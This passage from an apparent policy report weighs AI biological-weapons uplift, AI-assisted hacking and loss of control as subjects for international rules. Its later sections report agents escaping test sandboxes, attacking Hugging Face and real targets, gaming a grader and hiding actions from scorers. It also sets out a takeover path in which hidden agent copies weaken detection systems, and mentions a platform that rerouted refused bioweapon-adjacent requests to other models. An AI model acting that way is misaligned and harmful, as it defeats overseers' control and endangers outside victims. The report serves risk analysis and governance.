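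In the original count, 56 people with AI had chosen correctly and only 12 had succeeded, a rate of 21%, so the hands-on work looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used both the right components and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, nearly twice the earlier figure. (Those 29 may also have been the ablest participants, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%.)

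This matters because developers can correct bad advice much faster than people can learn hands-on skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial today could well show more uplift.

The only other laboratory trial to report a difference in favour of AI was a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, published in December 2025. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reports that ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, and that three of the five with AI succeeded at the first try, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to AI about one time in four. An AI model also gave wrong instructions during preparations, repeatedly telling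 people to press a red button on a machine that didn't have one.

### How to read a trial that finds no difference

Suppose that 5% of beginners succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. A government would certainly want to know about a doubling like that. By the usual standards, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its "power") and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

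$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 430.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. The rest of the numerator measures how much results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers hope to see. If that difference is half as large, the trial needs about four times as many people.

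Hong and colleagues had about 76 people in each group. That was a reasonable number when they planned the trial, because they expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, warns in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the group's success rate would have been 7.8%, and the headlines would have said that AI users did better.

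The trial is still fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is very weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers would almost certainly have noticed if AI had enabled half the beginners to finish, and they had a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of finishing.

### What companies test, and why they added safeguards

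AI companies mostly test whether people can write a good plan, because planning trials are quicker and safer than laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one such trial by the developer Reflection. Beginners had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Outside experts helped list 14 things a workable plan should contain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

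Comparing a new model with an existing one shows whether releasing it would add to the danger people already face. This is sensible for a single company, but if every developer makes only this comparison, each release can add a little danger without looking alarming. Adding a third test group that uses no AI would show how much the total danger has risen.

The newest models seem to help experts, at least with written plans. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates planned catastrophic scenarios with and without AI. They earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without it, although no plan was fully workable. Two trials from 2024, one by Anthropic with 30 experts and one by RAND with 15 teams, found no significant uplift. The trials used different tasks and marking schemes, so the apparent rise may not reflect a real trend. *Artificial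 intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against comparing such estimates directly.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous. They did so because they could no longer rule out that the models would help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a similar reason for the tighter limits on Claude Fable 5. Tests had clearly shown that Anthropic's 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. The evidence for current models is no longer clear, so Anthropic restricts a wide range of biological questions as a precaution. The safeguards therefore reflect the companies' uncertainty, and governments shouldn't treat them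 as proof that the models help people make these weapons.

### What Anthropic and Google found in use

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which scientists used its models for work that could support biological weapons. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds the names of countries, institutions and biological agents.

The most troubling case involved a platform that gave dozens of researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to American models. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project, at a military research institute, would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer then built a system that sent requests to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator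 was back within days.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A third user had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, draft a whole grant application in about an hour on how some viruses disable the immune system. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned toxins, in projects with largely medical aims. In one, the researcher asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in official progress reports.

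Anthropic says that the cases do not show an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of use linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, sounds more definite, but in the article Anthropic's head of threat intelligence calls the situation "incredibly nuanced". Only Anthropic has seen the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether it read them correctly, and its figures leave out any misuse it failed to notice.

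The platform case is nonetheless a documented example of the weakest-link problem, and the best evidence so far that one company's safeguards are not enough. Anthropic's filter worked, but the platform then used another company's model. If a rival's model in another country will answer, strict American rules mainly affect which company gets the customer.

Google's September report, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, includes a case of a single user trying to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. That description comes from *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security think tank in Washington. An innocent explanation is much less plausible here than for a grant application, but a guide belongs to the knowledge stage, and the user may have had no laboratory.

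AI agents that act without being asked would be a separate danger. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (Homeland Security Newswire, October 2026) finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

### The case that AI changes little

James Lewis thinks the main barrier to using biological weapons comes after they are made. He argues that they are easy to make but unpredictable, difficult to deploy and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. He counts only two uses, one in a salad bar and one in a subway car. AI can help design a more sophisticated weapon, but it doesn't change any of those reasons not to use one.

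Lewis leaves out the Japanese army's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War and the poisoned letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. (The 1995 Tokyo subway attack killed people with a chemical weapon rather than a biological one.) Still, there were few biological attacks for a century in which many governments and some terrorists had the chance to carry them out.

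The argument is strongest for armies, which want weapons they can aim. It is much weaker for someone who expects to die too or doesn't care who dies. Such people exist, but as Transformer points out, they rarely have deep biological expertise as well. Amodei worries that AI will supply it. The rarity of past attacks is therefore reassuring only if the cause was a lack of motive rather than a lack of skill. We can't tell which from history, because until recently the same people usually lacked both.

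Other sceptics think that hands-on skill is the bottleneck. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that every step in a long chain has to succeed. With seven steps and a 50% chance at each, fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeds. She accepts that AI helps substantially with research and planning, but expects the physical steps to stay difficult for anyone without training or very large resources.

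Her arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI makes success at a step 1.4 times as likely, roughly the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues, a 50% chance of success becomes 70%.

| Steps that AI improves | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Two | 1.5% |
| All seven | 8.2% |

AI that helps with only two steps doubles a very small chance of success, while AI that helps a little with every step raises it tenfold. The disagreement is therefore more about how many steps AI helps with than about how much it helps with any one of them. AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that it helps with quite a few, but their completion rate showed no sign of the compounding in the table. Real steps are also not independent, since a person who is good at one is probably good at the next. People can also repeat a step that fails.

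### Lone actors, groups and states

Much of this argument concerns a lone beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* separates several kinds of user, because the same model can help them in different ways. A lone actor gets information and troubleshooting advice but still has to do the work. An organised group can divide the work among people with different skills. An insider at a laboratory already has the materials and permission to handle them, so safeguards on the model matter less. A state gains less in relative terms because it already employs experts, but a small improvement to a large programme could do more harm than a big improvement to a beginner's work.

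Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo attack, shows why groups are hard to judge. It had money, trained scientists and years to work, yet its attempts at biological weapons apparently hurt nobody. The sect had most of what AI can't provide, but it seems to have lacked someone to explain its failures, which is help the best models now give on written tests. This weakens the sceptical argument that if such a group failed, one person with a chatbot has little hope.

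Both laboratory trials tested beginners, but the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, several with state backing. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists, who may be more dangerous than beginners.

States might also use AI to design something new. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped them design complete, working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs worked, and all of them infect only bacteria. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) argues that the viruses weren't really new, because the researchers had trained the model on many close relatives of the virus they asked for. Specialists with a good laboratory did this work, so it has little bearing on what a beginner could do.

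AI could push states towards biological weapons even if it gave them no technical help. In an article for NTI, Nathan Paxton argues that a government's decision to seek such weapons depends on its wider goals and on how it interprets its rivals' intentions. China might see its exclusion from a powerful dual-use technology as a threat, and might then reassess American intentions in biology too. Each side would see the other's precautions as threatening, which political scientists call a security dilemma.

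There is some precedent for this. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the secret Soviet programme who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really given up their weapons. The argument is still speculative for AI, since Paxton describes what China may come to think rather than what its leaders have said. But if he is right, secrecy about AI and biology is dangerous in itself, and the United States and China would both gain from showing each other what their safeguards are for, even if every trial found no uplift.

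### Chemical weapons

Governments and companies often mention chemical and biological weapons together. Anthropic, for example, assesses known weapons of both kinds under one heading in a risk report. Grouping them makes sense for a filter that has to block requests about either, but the two dangers differ in ways that matter for an international agreement.

Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s, Syria used them in the 2010s, and Aum Shinrikyo showed that a private group could too, so the argument that nobody uses such weapons fails for chemical ones. But a chemical agent doesn't multiply, so an attacker needs much more of it to harm many people. Materials and production are therefore larger obstacles than they are for a pathogen, and AI can't manufacture ingredients. This reasoning suggests that AI may add less to the danger from chemical weapons than from biological ones, but it isn't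 based on measurements.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares studies of human users, but nearly all of them are about biology alone, so they offer little evidence about chemical weapons. The clearest exception is Anthropic's 2024 trial, which mixed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks and found no significant uplift. It spread 30 experts across those four fields, so it could easily have missed an effect in chemistry. The laboratory results on biology don't carry over to chemistry, because the manual skills are different. If governments want one rule for both kinds of weapon, they should ask developers to report the chemical results separately.

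### Laboratory accidents

Pathogens can also escape by accident. In 1979, a leak from a secret Soviet weapons facility killed more than 60 people nearby. Leaks from civilian laboratories are "not uncommon", according to a BMJ article in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, though most do far less damage.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the British-American research organisation GovAI, argues that AI could make accidents more common because more people will attempt more ambitious experiments. It singles out hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that work outside the usual safety rules. This forecast is plausible, but nobody has yet counted accidents that AI helped to cause.

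The trials are also somewhat less reassuring when accidents are considered. A study of weapons counts a beginner who gets two thirds of the way through a dangerous procedure as a failure, but in real life that person may have infected themselves or their neighbours. Hong and colleagues found that AI helped people get further even when they didn't finish, which would worry a safety officer.

A ban on making biological weapons with AI would not prevent accidents, because the people involved aren't trying to make weapons. GovAI instead proposes requiring proof of safety training before anyone gets access to the most capable biological models, keeping a register of accidents and near misses, and setting rules on when an automated laboratory must stop an experiment. Rival governments should find these measures fairly easy to discuss, because no country wants an accidental epidemic and none has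 to accuse another of bad intentions to talk about preventing one.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful new evidence would be a laboratory trial with current models that included people with some biological training. Such a trial would be difficult to run because of its size. Participants in the 2025 trial had 39 four-hour sessions, so a trial of the same length with 430 people in each group would need more than 130,000 hours of laboratory time.

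Trials need far fewer people if they measure steps that people often complete. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, which is also 1.4-fold, takes about 90. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure separately, and reporting results for each kind of user. Researchers could then see how many links in Olvera's chain AI improves, which they can't tell from a single pass rate.

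If trained users with 2026 models did no better than people without AI at most steps, those who fear uplift should become much less worried. If AI users did clearly better at the physical steps as well as the planning, the argument about hands-on skill would be much weaker. Neither result would refute Lewis's argument, because no ethical trial can test whether somebody would release a weapon or whether it would work.

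For that, governments have to watch what people do. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, names three signs he is looking for:

- someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve an experimental problem that used to need expert judgment;
- someone orders a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence from a supplier, or runs one through an automated laboratory;
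- researchers prove that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

He wants governments to agree on such signs in advance. In 2023 he advised against alerting the president to two infections in a Cambodian village, because his team had already decided what would show that a pandemic was starting. The first sign will probably appear in a company's private records, so outsiders would have to rely on the company's word, as they now do with Anthropic's five cases. Independent investigators with access to those records could tell governments whether companies are interpreting the records correctly. The second sign depends on suppliers checking their orders.

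Britain may be able to pay for some of this work. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab is meant both to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Up to two thirds of its money would come from companies whose models it needs to judge.

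## Whether cyberattacks and loss of control belong on the list

Hackers have used AI against real victims for more than a year, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) have broken into outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. Cyberattacks and loss of control are therefore better documented than AI-made pathogens, for which the evidence comes mostly from tests. But both are difficult subjects for negotiation, because governments carry out cyberattacks themselves and experts disagree sharply about whether loss of control could ever do much damage.

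### How AI changes hacking

A hacker normally has to find a way into a network, steal passwords, move on to more valuable machines, copy what is there and stay hidden throughout. Most attempts fail, and skilled hackers have limited time, so a small organisation could often hope nobody would bother to attack it.

With AI agents, a failed attempt at an attack wastes little time or effort. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions in five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds. Most achieved nothing on their own, but together they gave the agents access, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face said that agents greatly increase the number of routes an attacker can test and the amount of evidence defenders have to read.

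AI also helps people find zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day attack that it believes criminals developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but their mistakes probably spoiled the plan. Google warned the software's maker, which fixed the flaw.

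Defenders can search for flaws with the same tools. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, OpenAI released a model for approved security professionals in August, and the model found unknown flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, which Google fixed. Browsers mostly install such fixes automatically, but a hospital may run old equipment that its staff are afraid to update.

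Measurements of what models can do have risen quickly. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported in May that Britain's AI security institute had found autonomous hacking ability doubling about every 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold rise in a year. According to gentic.news, the institute revised its estimate twice in five months, and new models from Anthropic and OpenAI then beat its latest projection. (The institute was still building tests with active defences, so the scores probably flatter the models somewhat.)

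OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by July the company's models had solved, at least once, 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a very difficult test of turning software flaws into working attacks. This month Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, which suggests that the best models can now do more than find ordinary software flaws.

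### Campaigns that used AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and banks, and got into several of them, according to The Record. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Claude AI Used by Chinese-Back Hackers in Spy Campaign* (2025) reports that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at only four to six important decisions per hack.

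Some specialists were less impressed. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that only a few of the attacks succeeded and that Claude often reported successes that hadn't happened. Automating 90% of the work is less useful if a person has to check all of it.

The campaigns reported in 2026 achieved more. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The Straits Times reports that the attack compromised some 400 million tax, vehicle, patient and electoral records, or about three for every person in Mexico. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations worldwide, some of which run critical infrastructure. A lead AI agent divided each job among other agents, and in one month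 the agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment.

According to CyberScoop, the same report covers both a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals.

These cases show that attackers use AI for most stages of an attack, but they don't measure how much AI adds to what attackers could already do. State hackers and criminals broke into government databases long before they had AI, and nobody knows how many of these victims they would have reached without it. Most of the cases also come from Anthropic, which sees only its own customers. A list of 50 targets can include very few successful break-ins.

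### Why governments won't ban a tool they use

Cyberattacks easily meet the cross-border test. The case on severity is weaker, because a company can restore its files from a backup and a power company can usually restart its network. But nobody can take back 400 million stolen records, and patients may die if a hospital loses its systems for long. The financial damage could also be severe. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. An attack ten times as costly would reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks.

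Countries can partly protect themselves against cyberattacks on their own, since fixing a software flaw works against any attacker. The bigger obstacle to including cyberattacks on the list is that governments have little shared interest in stopping them. State-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia already use AI to look for software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. The United States also hacks extensively, and it and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Governments hack to learn about weapons programmes, follow terrorists and prepare for war. They also hack to check whether other countries are keeping their promises, so a ban on hacking would remove one of the tools for enforcing every other ban.

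The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the June order covers. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it knows cyberattacks very well but has a reason to want such models for itself.

It would be hard to check whether countries were following a rule on cyberattacks, even if governments wanted one. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to it until 20 July. OpenAI was willing to admit responsibility, but a government that broke a treaty would try to make the attack look like someone else's work.

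### Narrower rules that might hold

Governments could agree not to launch cyberattacks on certain targets. In 2015 a UN expert group that included Americans, Russians and Chinese wrote a voluntary norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. The same month, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

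Hospitals are a better choice for a first rule on cyberattacks than power grids, which armies regard as military targets and want to be able to switch off. An army gains very little by attacking hospitals, and the laws of war already protect them. A rule against damaging hospital systems would also leave spies free to do most of what they do now.

Nuclear command systems need a stricter rule. An intruder who only wants to look around can seem to be preparing an attack, and a government that thinks it is about to lose control of its missiles may launch them. Two nuclear rivals would both be safer if neither entered the other's command systems at all. But each would also like to be able to disable the other's missiles in a war, and neither would let inspectors examine its computers to check that the rule was being followed.

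Countries are probably most likely to agree on keeping the strongest tools from criminals, because this restrains criminals rather than governments and protects an advantage that state hackers are losing. Governments have also seen the damage a leaked tool can do. In 2017 the WannaCry malware, which relied on a tool stolen from the National Security Agency, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Governments that shelter or use criminal hackers would be less willing to cooperate.

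Companies would have to check who their customers are before giving them a model's full hacking abilities, and guard the model itself. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Within days it was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access through a supplier (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). OpenAI expects that other models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. Restrictions like these can therefore give defenders some time to repair their systems, but perhaps only months. A rule would be more useful if it also required companies to pass on the flaws their models find.

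A short list of subjects for a first agreement should include sparing hospitals from cyberattacks and keeping criminals from getting the AI models that are best at hacking. Cyberattacks in general don't belong on the list.

### What happened in the tests of 2026

People who argue about loss of control often conflate three claims: that AI systems sometimes act against their operators' intentions, that such acts have reached external systems, and that such acts could become catastrophic. Someone can accept any of these claims without accepting the next.

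Little doubt remains that AI systems act against their operators' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents of agents defying users, breaking out of tests or faking results. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) repeats an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Most of these are not known to have caused harm. The larger count probably includes many trivial cases, so METR's 44 are more informative.

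Three organisations have published detailed accounts of agents that reached outside systems.

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** OpenAI meant its agents to take the ExploitGym test separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

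The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the work, but they expected the marking program to check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the marking. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were produced, so the attack gained them nothing.

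Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. This makes it the clearest published case of AI systems knowingly going beyond their task, and it shows that large numbers of them can cooperate to do so. It also shows how little OpenAI could see. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know how significant those messages were.

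The case does not show agents with a purpose beyond the test, or agents that kept running after people tried to stop them. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards. METR's account is limited because OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information, and because the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the records.

Anthropic's four cases began with a human mistake. An outside partner built hacking exercises for Anthropic, and Claude was wrongly told in the instructions that it had no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated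 systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three cases mainly as operational failures, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In September Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and took reckless risks to finish the task.

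The models worked alone, stuck to the exercise and didn't try to hide what they had done. Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. More worryingly, one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated.

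Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they didn't need to break out of the test environment to reach outside systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at a hacking exercise in July, using seven models. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to press a volunteer to accept harmful code in a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute stopped all the tests within an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm.

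Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 attempts. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible, but others misbehaved even with correct instructions.

The institute's researchers later replayed the situation and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce how often it attacked, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. It also reports similar results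 in models from other companies.

The strength of the tendency varies a lot between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models between 0% and 13%. In a replay modelled on the earlier cases, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models about 30%. This is decent evidence that training can reduce the problem. But a replay is a simulation, so a model that calls its target simulated is right, and nobody can be sure that it would behave the same way outside the simulation.

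All three accounts concern hacking tests with safeguards switched off. They say much less about an assistant that books flights or writes reports.

### Whether it could become catastrophic

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) describes how the rest might happen. Agents would first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They would weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would gain control of how the company's future AI was built. By then, governments and armies might depend on those AI systems.

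| Step towards catastrophe | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents break rules to finish a task | Strong, from several companies |
| Separate agents cooperate in doing so | Strong in OpenAI's case, with a smaller example in the British test |
| Agents hide what they do from people | Partial; OpenAI's agents altered some records of their actions, to deceive the marking program |
| A hidden group survives after people look for it | None in these accounts |
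| The group wins over newer models | None |
| It gains control of a company or a state | None |

Cotra's best argument concerns the third row. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing. These disguises were small experiments and fairly easy to spot, but the agents were only trying to fool an automated scorer. She thinks they could have hidden much more if they had been trying to fool human investigators, so a future group might give no such clear warning. She expects agents to be able to set up a lasting hidden group in about six months.

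The sceptics' best argument is that the bottom half of the table is empty. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do not dismiss the danger, but they argue that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction, for example, has to explain why people everywhere would fail to intervene, adapt or recover. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, interfered with each other and lost their access when the company acted.

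Ross McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, said the Hugging Face attack reflected a containment problem more than a new kind of attacker. McKerchar says in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that familiar security practices still decide whether attackers or defenders win. There is considerable support for this view. Anthropic's models mostly got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords, and a careful volunteer was enough to stop the worst attack in the British test. But OpenAI's agents got out even though the company is one of the world's richest technology companies and had every reason to follow those practices.

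Another common objection is that the agents were only doing what people had asked, which was to pass a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that researchers always expected misalignment to look like this, with a system pursuing the goal it was given in a way nobody wanted. The reply shows convincingly that a harmless goal can lead to harmful acts, but agents that want to pass a test may have little reason to seize a company, and would have no reason to continue once the test was over. However, OpenAI saw some agents stop working on their own tasks and start collecting passwords and access for the group. The disagreement is largely about how much weight to give that behavior.

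AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher. The survey predates agents of this kind. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams. Stanciuc reports that Bengio acknowledged at the Security Council that many people suspect such warnings are marketing. But the British institute, which sells nothing, found the same behaviour.

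These numbers are guesses, and the table helps explain why they differ so much. Suppose two people agree about everything that happened in July. If one gives each of the last three steps a one in five chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the overall probability is below 1%. If the other gives each of them a four in five chance, it is about 50%.

Company tests have not been a reliable guide either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and warned that misbehaviour might have escaped notice, partly because models can detect when they are being tested. In August Anthropic discovered that an early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of the risk that rest on such tests, though it doesn't make catastrophe likely.

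### How the two risks compare with biological weapons

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks using AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | Mixed; high test scores, but no clear benefit to beginners in the largest laboratory trial | Strong that attackers use AI; weaker on how much it adds | Strong that agents break bounds and reach outside systems; indirect for catastrophe |
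| Severity | Could kill millions; nobody can recall a pathogen | Usually recoverable; could cost hundreds of billions and some lives | Little damage so far; possibly the worst of the three |
| Shared interest | Strong | Weak between states, better against criminals | Strong in principle; weaker for a state that trusts its own controls |

Loss of control does well on most of the five tests. Agents have already crossed borders, and national action protects a country less against this risk than against any other. Rival governments also share a reason to worry. The Indian Express reports that China's Moonshot AI has disclosed rogue behaviour, as have Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want a laboratory's runaway agents to break into a rival's ministry and be mistaken for government spies.

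The difficulty is wording the rule. Countries could easily agree that "AI must stay under human control", but compliance would be almost impossible to check. A rule about testing would be much more practical. Governments could require developers to isolate models whose safeguards are off, monitor them as they run, and report any contact with outside systems. Such a rule would have covered the events in all three accounts from 2026. The organisations involved have since tightened their own practices along these lines, so they would have to do little more than they say they already do. The rule would not by itself stop a catastrophe of the sort Cotra describes, but it would make it harder for one to start unnoticed.

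Loss of control therefore belongs on the list, although nobody has shown that its worst outcome is likely. The case for including it rests on how bad that outcome could be and how little the first precautions require.

### Evidence that would change the answer

The most useful evidence on cyberattacks would be about damage. Hospitals and insurers could report how often AI-assisted attacks succeed and what they cost, and software makers could track whether they fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. If losses rose steeply even among organisations that install fixes promptly, countries' own defences would no longer look adequate, and the case for international rules would be much stronger. If a promise to spare hospitals held through a real crisis between two of the states that do the most hacking, that would also show that narrow rules can work.

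For loss of control, researchers should look for the missing steps in Cotra's path. It would be alarming if agents tried to keep running after their task had ended, hid from people as well as from scoring programs, or recruited newer models. It would be reassuring if misbehaviour in tests they could not recognise as tests kept falling as models became more capable.

Outsiders need extensive access to investigate such incidents. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four cases for an initial eight weeks. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. OpenAI's investigators had six days on site.

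## Whether countries can agree where the danger begins

Rules for isolating and monitoring risky models can only work if governments agree which models are risky. To agree, governments need a shared scientific finding that a danger is real and a threshold, which is a measurable point at which a developer's extra duties begin. Two international groups of scientists now produce such findings. Governments promised in 2024 to work towards common thresholds for severe risks, but they still have none.

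### Who could make the finding

The UN's scientific panel takes candidates from every country. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), people apply through an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 of them, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. The first list came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

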